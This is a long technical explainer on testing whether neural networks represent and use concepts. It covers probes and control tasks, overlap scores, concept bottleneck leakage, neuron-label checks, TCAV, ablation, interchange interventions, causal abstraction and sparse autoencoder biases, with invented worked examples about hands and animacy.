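Concepts that affect one another are harder to match. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person would expect a network's "temperature" activation to be linked to its "colour" activation in the same way. Both activations could track the right things in pictures even if the network had no link between them. To check for the link, a researcher has to intervene on the activations as well as the scene.

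### Reading a concept with a probe

Researchers seldom have knobs, so they usually start with labelled examples and a linear probe. If *z* is the list of activations for a picture, the probe answers "hand" when

*v*·*z* + *b* > 0,

where training chooses the direction *v* and the offset *b* to separate pictures with hands from pictures without. When a probe does well on new pictures, the activations contain information that a simple rule can use to sort pictures like these. When it does badly, the network may lack the concept or may encode it in a way that isn't linear.

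One worry is that the probe does the work itself. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, just as it could from the raw pixels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these control labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

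selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control labels, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe memorised the control labels so well that its high accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

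Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe with both sets of labels.

But that explanation also makes the control score harder to interpret, because the word's identity is already in the network rather than added by the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

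Decoys are a bigger problem, because random labels can show that a probe isn't memorising but not which of two closely correlated concepts it reads. A probe that reads "thing moving an object" would do well on the hand labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

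A control can test whether a probe relies on a particular decoy, a feature that correlates with the intended concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, but other information no longer helps. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

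The same control would work for hands. In the invented test, the researcher could shuffle the hand labels among the 500 pictures with movement, and separately among the 500 without. Answering "hand" whenever something moves would still score 95 per cent, so a probe that had learned only the decoy would do no better than this control, while a perfect hand probe would beat it by 5 points. Both probes would beat a control with completely random labels by about 50 points.

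### Probes that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how often real probes learn decoys. They used ResNet50, a common image classifier, and 148 kinds of object such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then collected pictures that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They used those pictures as the positive examples for a second probe, so the second "horse" probe was trained without any pictures of horses.

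Standard probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and probes trained on data that never included the object were right 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

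These figures may overstate the problem. The second probe's examples were chosen using the first probe, so its direction was bound to be somewhat similar to the first one's. Some of the misleading pictures may also have contained things that look like horses, from which a probe could learn something about horses.

A more direct experiment replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 83 per cent to 55 per cent, close to chance. The oddness of the resulting pictures could explain some of the fall, but other results also suggest that the probes relied on the background. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture contributed to a probe's answer, only 16 per cent of the positive evidence lay on the object. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they were detecting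 sky.

The researchers also trained probes to mark where in the picture the object was. Those that used the same weights at every position scored 61 per cent on random backgrounds, the best result of any method. They scored only 73 per cent on ordinary pictures, so someone choosing a probe by that measure would have rejected them.

### Measuring overlap

Probes look for a chosen concept anywhere in the activations. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a single unit instead and asks which concept on a list fits it best. The method compares the parts of each picture where the unit is strongly active with the parts that people have marked as showing the concept. The score is the intersection over union:

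IoU = (area where both are present) / (area where at least one is present).

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate why both parts of the fraction matter. They imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for pets. Here the score counts whole pictures instead of areas:

| Proposed label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
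|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap score identifies "pet" as the right label. The first share can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog", which is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any such score. They randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, or added labels where the concept was absent, either of which should lower a sensible score. They tested 18 scores, and only five passed both checks. IoU passed, but perhaps the most common method failed, which is to show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether they fit the label. The researchers present these checks as a minimum, so passing them doesn't make a score reliable.

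A decoy can still get a high overlap score. In the invented test, a unit for "thing moving an object" would be active for 500 pictures, and 510 pictures show hands. The unit is active and a hand is visible in 480 pictures, and at least one of these is true in 530, so the IoU for the label "hand" is 480/530, or about 0.91. Comparing areas within each picture is stricter, and would expose a unit that responds to the table. But the thing moving the object is usually the hand, so a unit for either concept would respond to the same pixels. And if the list of labels includes "hand" but nothing about movement, the unit will be labeled "hand" because no better label is available.

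### Comparing similarities

A researcher can also check a network without proposing a label for any part of it. She shows the same pictures to people and to the network, then records how similar people find each pair and how similar the network's representations of that pair are. A high correlation between the two sets of similarities means that, for these pictures, pairs that people find more similar also tend to have more similar representations in the network.

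The odd-one-out choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for training can also serve as a check, provided the network was not trained on the ones used. A useful triplet here is a hand lifting a cup, a hand at rest and a claw lifting a cup. If the network sorts by hands, the claw is the odd one out, but if it sorts by movement, the resting hand is. People would probably choose the claw, though someone who had just been asked about actions might well choose the resting hand.

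Random triplets would rarely reveal the difference. In the invented test, only about 14 per cent of them would include any of the 50 pictures on which the concepts disagree, and in many of those some other difference between the pictures would decide the choice. A network could therefore agree closely with people overall and still have the wrong concept of a hand. The test could also miss a concept that the network does have, because strong features can dominate the similarities.

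### Networks that must name their concepts first

All these methods look for concepts in an already trained network. A concept bottleneck model instead has named concepts built into it. One part of the model learns from human labels to predict concepts such as "tail" and "fur", and a second part predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to an answer, and can correct a wrongly predicted concept to get a new answer.

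The concept names can mislead, because the concept values can carry extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and cites two 2021 papers on it, one by Margeloiu and colleagues and one by Mahinpei and colleagues. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Both animals have tails and fur, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But the model's values are numbers between 0 and 1, and it might give "tail" a value of 0.91 for cats and 0.97 for dogs. Both values correctly round to "yes", but the second part of the model can still use the difference between them to tell the animals apart.

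One of several measures of leakage, used in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, with negative results counted as zero. If the model tells cats from dogs correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the true concepts allow at most 50 per cent, the leakage is 30 percentage points. This measure can miss leakage in a model that makes other mistakes, because the accuracy gained from the leak may only offset the accuracy lost to those mistakes.

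Marconato and colleagues look at concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. They compare the best predictor that can use the concept values with the best one that can't:

*Λ* = (best average log-likelihood with the values) − (best average log-likelihood without them).

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a predictor without the concept values can do no better than give each animal a probability of one half, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69. If a predictor with the values gives the right animal a probability of 0.8 in 80 per cent of cases and 0.2 in the rest, it averages −0.50. The difference, *Λ*, is about 0.19. They prove that *Λ* is zero whenever the concept values match the person's concepts, as they define matching. The reverse doesn't hold, so a model without leakage can still have the wrong concepts.

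They also describe leakage in a model trained on pictures of simple shapes, labelled by shape and size. Every training picture had the shape in the centre. When shapes later appeared near the corners, their positions could be inferred from the model's values for shape and size. The model had never had to keep position out of those values, because position had not varied in training.

Correcting a concept in a leaky model can remove information that the model uses. If a value of 0.91 for "tail" also hints that the animal is a cat, the model loses that hint when a user changes the value to 1. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that corrections may lower a leaky model's accuracy for this reason.

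The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second part of the model receives it. This removes the decimals, but the model's mistakes can still carry information, for example if it misses tails more often on cats. Other remedies penalise information beyond the concept or restrict which concepts can influence which answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) includes the view that models leak because the list of concepts is too short for the task, in which case adding unnamed concepts may help.

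A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much information each predicted concept carries about the answer beyond what its true value carries. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based model, a design others have proposed as a remedy, scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

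None of these remedies would stop a bottleneck model from learning a decoy. If hands were moving something in nearly all of its labelled pictures, its "hand" output could represent movement even if no information leaked through the output's decimals.

### Testing the labels of neurons

Automatic methods now describe thousands of individual neurons, usually based on the pictures that activate each one most. Each description is a guess that researchers can test on new pictures.

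Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this with an image generator. They discard neurons that have no clear preference, group the pictures that most activate each remaining neuron, and propose labels using a model that matches text with images. They then generate new pictures from each label and measure the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron, the activation rate was 98 per cent for the label "curly dense coat" but only 26 per cent for a label about whiskers.

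On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. The comparison is uneven because they removed labels with below-average rates before calculating their average. Without that step, the average was 73 per cent. The gain from better labels is therefore probably closer to 15 points than 28, and part of that may come from leaving out neurons without a clear preference.

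The activation rate also can't detect a label that is too narrow. It is the same kind of measure as the second share in the pets example, where "dog" got a perfect score for a unit that responds to all pets. To catch this, the researchers would also have to test pictures that don't fit the label.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier and searched the web for pictures of each label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 labels passed. On further pictures, 29 of those 32 neurons responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to pictures of the other labels.

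A neuron can respond significantly more to the concept it is labelled with than to other pictures, and still respond to many other things. The result for the neuron labelled "crosswalk" is convincing, because its median activation was 3.20 for crosswalks and zero for other pictures. The result for "fence" is less convincing, because the medians were 3.07 and 1.61. Six of the confirmed neurons had the label "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scenes the classifier had learned to name. These neurons might respond to snow, to peaks, or to white ground under a blue sky, and testing them on web pictures of snowy mountains may not show which, because those pictures tend to contain all three.

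With enough neurons and labels, some will also match by chance. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) compared about 4,600 neurons in TabPFN, a network for data in tables, with 660 categories of medical diagnosis, or about three million pairs. To see how strong a match could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled which patient had which diagnoses. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons matched a specific diagnosis more strongly than chance would explain. The network may still represent many of the other diagnoses as patterns across neurons, which this test would miss.

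A neuron labelled "hand" could pass all of these tests and still represent movement. Pictures generated from the word "hand", or found by searching the web for it, may mostly show hands holding something. Pictures of a hand lying still on a blanket and a claw lifting a cup would be a much harder test of the label.

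## How can one tell whether the network uses the concept?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers for each scene. The first is 1 if the actor is animate and −1 if it isn't, and the second indicates where the actor will go next. If the next layer uses only the second number, a probe can read animacy from the layer perfectly, but changing the first number will never change the output. Real networks can easily contain unused information like this, because animacy correlates with legs, faces and other features that the network uses for other purposes.

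In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require a representation to carry information, to be used by the system, and to be capable of being wrong. The last requirement shows why a role in inference matters. If a network treats a wind-up mouse as animate and so predicts that the mouse will follow the cheese, the mistaken state explains the mistaken prediction, whereas a state with no effect on predictions can't explain any mistake.

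The main ways to test whether a network uses a concept are to change its activations or to estimate the effect of changing them. These tests differ in how precisely they specify what should happen to the output.

### Is the output sensitive to the concept?

The least demanding test measures whether the output would respond to a small push toward the concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018 as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A researcher first trains a linear probe for the concept, which gives a direction *v*. For each picture *x*, the sensitivity of an output such as "zebra" is then

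*S*(*x*) = *v* · ∇*y*(*h*),

where *h* is the layer's activations for *x*, *y*(*h*) is the score for "zebra", and the gradient ∇*y* measures how that score responds to small changes in *h*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. If a push toward "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. Directions learned from random pictures also get scores, so researchers check that the concept's score differs from those.

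In the two-number layer, *v* is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is zero for every scene and the test correctly finds that animacy has no effect.

However, the TCAV score counts only the sign of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the output can score as highly as one that determines it. The direction comes from a probe, so it may also point partly toward a decoy. Schut (2025) showed this in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* with pictures of coloured shapes. When red shapes were more often triangles, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got higher TCAV scores for the class of striped triangles, although a striped triangle needn't be red. Similarly, "hand" could score highly for the prediction "the cup will move" in a network that responds only to movement.

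### Removing the concept

A stronger test removes the concept and measures how much worse the network does. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher replaces the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*,

which sets the reading along *v* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. This is called ablation. The result is the rise in the network's error, compared with the rise after removing random directions. If removing "animate" lowered accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent and removing a random direction lowered it only to 94, the network would clearly need something along that direction.

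The network might still be using a decoy, a different concept whose direction overlaps with the one removed. Suppose the directions for "hand" and "movement" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing the "hand" direction also removes 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the strength of a pure movement signal. A network that used only movement would therefore do worse, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it used hands.

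A small drop in performance after ablation can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large language models have backup components that normally do little but become active when another component is removed. A concept the network normally relies on would then look unnecessary. Ablation also tests little about the concept's role in inference, because it checks only whether the network does worse, not whether particular answers change as predicted.

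### Swapping "animate" between a girl and a suitcase

An interchange intervention does predict particular answers. The researcher runs the network on one scene, the source, and records the part of its activations that supposedly carries the concept. She then runs it on another scene, the base, and replaces that part with the recorded value. If the concept lies along a single direction *v*, the new activations are

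*h*′ = *h*_base + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*_base)*v*.

If the reading along *v* is 3 for a girl and −1 for a suitcase, the swap shifts the activations for the girl by −4 along *v* and changes nothing else.

In scenes like those of Treger and Ullman, people follow an object to its new place and suitcases repeat their earlier path. A researcher might suspect that a network trained on such scenes uses this rule: answer with the side the actor went to before, unless the actor is animate and the objects have traded places, in which case answer with the other side.

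In one scene, a girl went left to a cake, and the cake then traded places with a bag. The girl should follow the cake, so the normal answer is "right". In another scene, a suitcase went right, and the objects there also traded places. The suitcase should repeat its path, so the normal answer is also "right". If the researcher swaps only "animate" between the scenes, both answers should become "left", because the girl should repeat her path and the suitcase should follow the object it reached before. Neither scene gave the answer "left" before the swap, so copying an answer from one scene to the other couldn't produce this result.

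The table shows eight such swaps with invented results. In the last two base scenes, the objects stay where they were, so both kinds of actor should go to the same side as before.

| Base scene | Normal answer | Source actor (its own answer) | Expected after swap | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl went left, objects traded | right | suitcase (right) | left | left |
| Suitcase went right, objects traded | right | girl (right) | left | left |
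| Dog went right, objects traded | left | book (left) | right | **left** |
| Book went left, objects traded | left | dog (left) | right | right |
| Girl went left, objects traded | right | dog (left) | right | right |
| Suitcase went right, objects traded | right | book (left) | right | right |
| Girl went left, objects stayed | left | suitcase (right) | left | left |
| Suitcase went right, objects stayed | right | dog (left) | right | **left** |

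The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the rule predicts. Here it is 6/8, or 75 per cent. If the swaps had no effect, the score would be 50 per cent, because the answer should stay the same in only the last four rows. If the swaps carried over the source's answer instead of its animacy, the score would be zero.

Mistakes are in bold. In the last row, the answer changed even though animacy shouldn't matter there, so the swap probably transferred something besides animacy. Eight pairs are also too few for a firm conclusion, since random guessing would get at least six of them right about one time in seven.

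The table can't show whether the swap transferred only the actor's animacy or its whole identity, because a suitcase represented as a girl should also follow the object. If the network can also name the actor, it should still answer "suitcase" after a swap that transferred only animacy.

### From one variable to an algorithm

The rule in this example is a small algorithm with one intermediate variable, "animate". Causal abstraction extends the test to algorithms with any number of variables. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the method's central idea is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they also behave the same way when corresponding internal values are changed.

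To compare them, a researcher needs an alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this as an assignment of some part of the network to each variable in the algorithm, along with a function that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

*τ*(network run with intervention *i*) = algorithm run with intervention *ω*(*i*),

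where *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's values and *ω* translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In the animacy example, *i* replaces the reading along *v*, and *ω*(*i*) changes "animate" from yes to no.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case in which this worked. The task was to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network trained on the task, researchers couldn't find sets of units that corresponded to these intermediate decisions, because each decision was spread over many units. They found the decisions after rotating the space of activations.

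The method that found the rotation is distributed alignment search. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation by gradient descent, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. For each pair of scenes, the error it reduces is

−log *p*(*y** | base scene, swap from source scene),

where *y** is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. A researcher could use this method to find a direction for "animate" and then test it on pairs that the search had not used. But because the search chooses the direction that makes the swaps succeed, their success is weaker evidence than it would be for a direction found in some other way.

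### Swaps that open an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how a successful swap can mislead. For example, another layer could have two numbers, (1, 0) for the girl and (−1, 0) for the suitcase. The next layer does not use the first number. Its prediction would change if the second number rose, but that number is 0 in both scenes, so animacy does not affect the output here.

We can also swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The girl's reading is 1/√2 and the suitcase's is −1/√2, a difference of √2, so the swap adds √2 × *v*, or (1, 1), to the suitcase's activations, which become (0, 1). The prediction changes because the second number has risen. The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which distinguishes the scenes but has no effect on the prediction, with a dormant one, which could affect the prediction but doesn't distinguish the scenes.

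Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in a language model that had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. A learned direction seemed to carry the position of a name, but according to an earlier analysis, its layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that held up in further experiments, so they don't reject swaps altogether.

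Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can be genuine even if later layers don't use part of it, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the activations were (1, 1) for the girl and (−1, −1) for the suitcase. The same diagonal swap would give the suitcase exactly the girl's activations. The direction would correctly describe how this network encodes animacy, although the next layer still doesn't use the first number.

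The reply is sound but limited, and a further swap can distinguish the two cases. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every learned swap with a full swap, which replaces the entire state at the same place and involves no learning. In Wu's case, the full swap raises the second number by 2, as the diagonal swap does. In the illusory case, the full swap turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and has no effect on the output.

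Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the illusory case, the diagonal swap adds 1 to the second number, and a swap along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 subtracts 1.

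Published results contain many such excesses. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the search's objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it measures only whether an answer changed, not how strongly.

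Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that two genuine representations of the same variable normally cancel each other out. They think this is possible but probably not common enough to explain their results.

### Mappings that fit any network

A more general objection concerns the translation between network and algorithm. Rotations are a narrow class of translations, and causal abstraction as such doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

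- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because no information about the input is lost. If every scene produces a different state, a flexible enough translation can act as a lookup table that maps each state to whatever values the algorithm needs.

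Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task, which their theorem doesn't cover. On the name-completion task, flexible translations reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in untrained language models with random weights. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This is a practical reason to prefer linear translations, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally.

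Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such claim explains much. They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who compares faces by a general rule should be able to apply it to arrows, and an algorithm found in a network should likewise work on inputs not used in the search. There is some experimental support for this reply: a flexible translation did badly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data. For animacy, the equivalent test would use new actors, such as a cat and an umbrella.

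### Linear mappings can fail too

*Parasite Features* shows that a linear translation can appear to find a concept the network doesn't use, even when tested on new examples. The paper uses an invented grammatical rule under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". A competent language model of English has no reason to follow this rule. Yet a linear translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a direction along which swapping "man" for "woman" pushed the model toward plural verbs, even in sentences held out from training. The translation had combined a direction that separates the genders with an unrelated one that controls the verb. Unlike Makelov's dormant direction, both can be active when the model runs normally.

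The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers had suggested that it uses a "carry the one" variable. Rotations couldn't locate this variable, but the more flexible linear translation found two dimensions that passed the swap test. Ablation, a less specific test, then exposed a problem that the swaps had missed. Removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. Backup components could explain why the loss was so small, but the result is still strong evidence that the model doesn't need these dimensions to add.

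The animacy table partly protects against this kind of mistake. In its first and third rows, the swap makes an animate actor inanimate, but the answer should change to "left" in one and to "right" in the other, so a direction that only pushed answers to one side would fail. A direction that switched the network between following and repeating could still pass, even if the network never normally connected it to animacy. A researcher should therefore also remove the supposed variable and check that the network stops distinguishing girls from suitcases, and compare the swap with a swap of the whole state.

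### Using swaps to train the network

The same procedure can put a variable into a network. Distributed alignment search keeps the network fixed and learns where the variable is. Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead chooses the place in advance and trains the network's weights until swaps there have the right effect. For the animacy task, the objective could be

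*L* = *L*_answer + *λL*_swap,

where *L*_answer is the error on ordinary scenes, *L*_swap is the error after swaps, measured against the rule's predictions, and *λ* sets the balance. If swapping the chosen units between the girl and the suitcase left the answer at "right", the training step would adjust the weights to make "left" more likely.

*CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary teacher–student training, in which one network learns only to copy another's outputs. A student could copy every answer about girls and suitcases by memorising each actor's habits, but it would then fail the swaps. *CAuSE* says its method guarantees that interventions will have matching effects, but training on a limited set of pairs can't guarantee this, because the network might succeed on those pairs and fail on others.

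The method fixes the concept's location in the network before the network learns the concept. According to the inaccessibility argument, genes can't do this for most human concepts. The method requires the designer to know the rule and to be able to tell during training which actors are animate, perhaps with the detector for self-propelled motion suggested earlier. Because the network is trained to be accurate on the training swaps, high accuracy on them would be a poor test of whether it uses the concept, and the researcher would need to test it on swaps involving new actors and scenes.

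## Do interpretability tools overlook inconspicuous concepts?

A feature that is inconspicuous in the input can also be inconspicuous inside the network, even if the network depends on it. In the small network mentioned earlier, an easy feature accounted for about ten times as much of the variance in the layer before the output as a hard one did, although the network had learned both equally well. This is a problem for interpretability because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, many methods measure a feature's importance by the variance it accounts for.

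The original experiments are in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024). The network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one of them, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. To measure a feature's share of the variance, the researchers used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from that feature alone:

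*R*² = 1 − (average of ‖*Wf*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h*(*x*)‖²),

where *f*(*x*) is the feature's value for input *x*, *h*(*x*) is the activations minus their mean, and *W* is the best linear predictor.

The network used both features. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction changed the network's answer about that feature but not about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as one would expect if the network encoded it more weakly.

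Networks learn easy features first, but this explains only part of the gap. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, so some of the feature's variance is in intermediate patterns rather than in the feature itself. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

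In one exception, ResNets represented the shape of a single object more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. So a network won't always represent an inconspicuous concept weakly, but how strongly it represents a concept is a poor guide to how much it uses that concept.

### When one feature is ten times as strong

Suppose a layer holds two independent features. "Something is moving" has the value 10 or −10, and "a hand is present" has the value 1 or −1, with each value equally common. The variances are 100 and 1, so movement accounts for about 99 per cent of the total variance. The next layer can still use both equally by giving the hand feature ten times the weight.

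Principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by variance, would put movement first. A researcher who kept enough directions to explain 95 per cent of the variance would keep only movement and discard the hand. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in their network. When they kept only the top two directions, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

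A similarity score can be just as misleading. In the example, the squared distance between the representations of two pictures is

*D* = 400*m* + 4*h*,

where *m* is 1 if the pictures differ in movement and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the same for hands. Across random pairs, *D* has a correlation of more than 0.999 with the distances in a network that represents only movement, but only about 0.01 with those in a network that represents only hands. The score would suggest that the network detects movement and nothing else.

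Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. Ignoring variance wouldn't solve this, because many of the low-variance directions in a layer are just noise.

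### Why sparse autoencoders favour strong features

Sparse autoencoders might seem to be the answer, since they are designed to find many features, not just the few strongest. Their use rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, provided only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates the activations *x* as

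*x̂* = *b* + Σ *z*_j*d*_j,

where *b* is a constant, each *d*_j is a learned direction, and *z*_j is the activity of the corresponding unit, called a latent. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ *z*_j,

with no *z*_j below zero. The second term penalises activity, so most latents stay off for any given input.

Lampinen and colleagues note that the first term favours features with high variance. Suppose a feature adds *a* units along its own direction when it is active, and that this direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. A latent that represents the feature with activation *z* contributes (*a* − *z*)² + *λz* to the loss, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. Compared with leaving the feature out, this lowers the loss by (*a* − *λ*/2)². If *λ* is 1, the reduction is 90.25 for a feature of strength 10 and 0.25 for one of strength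 1. If *λ* is 2 or more, the autoencoder does best by leaving out the weaker feature.

Autoencoders are also less likely to learn rare features, because representing a feature reduces the reconstruction error only when that feature is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features had similar strengths when active, but the most common appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

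Although the autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. They still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, partly because the most common 8 per cent of the features account for about 55 per cent of all the activity. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other designs still recovered almost none. So the failure depends partly on the design, not only on how rare the features are.

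### General features with gaps

Even a common feature can end up with an unreliable latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a specific feature can absorb a more general one. For example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" appears. Suppose the features for "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Separate latents for them would incur a penalty of 2*λ*, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions would incur only √2*λ*, about 1.41*λ*, and reconstruct the activations just as well. The autoencoder's loss is therefore lower if the latent for "starts with S" stays off for "short".

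Chanin and colleagues found this in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't activate for "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter. A latent for "short" carried that information instead. Switching it off strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but the effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the probe's direction.

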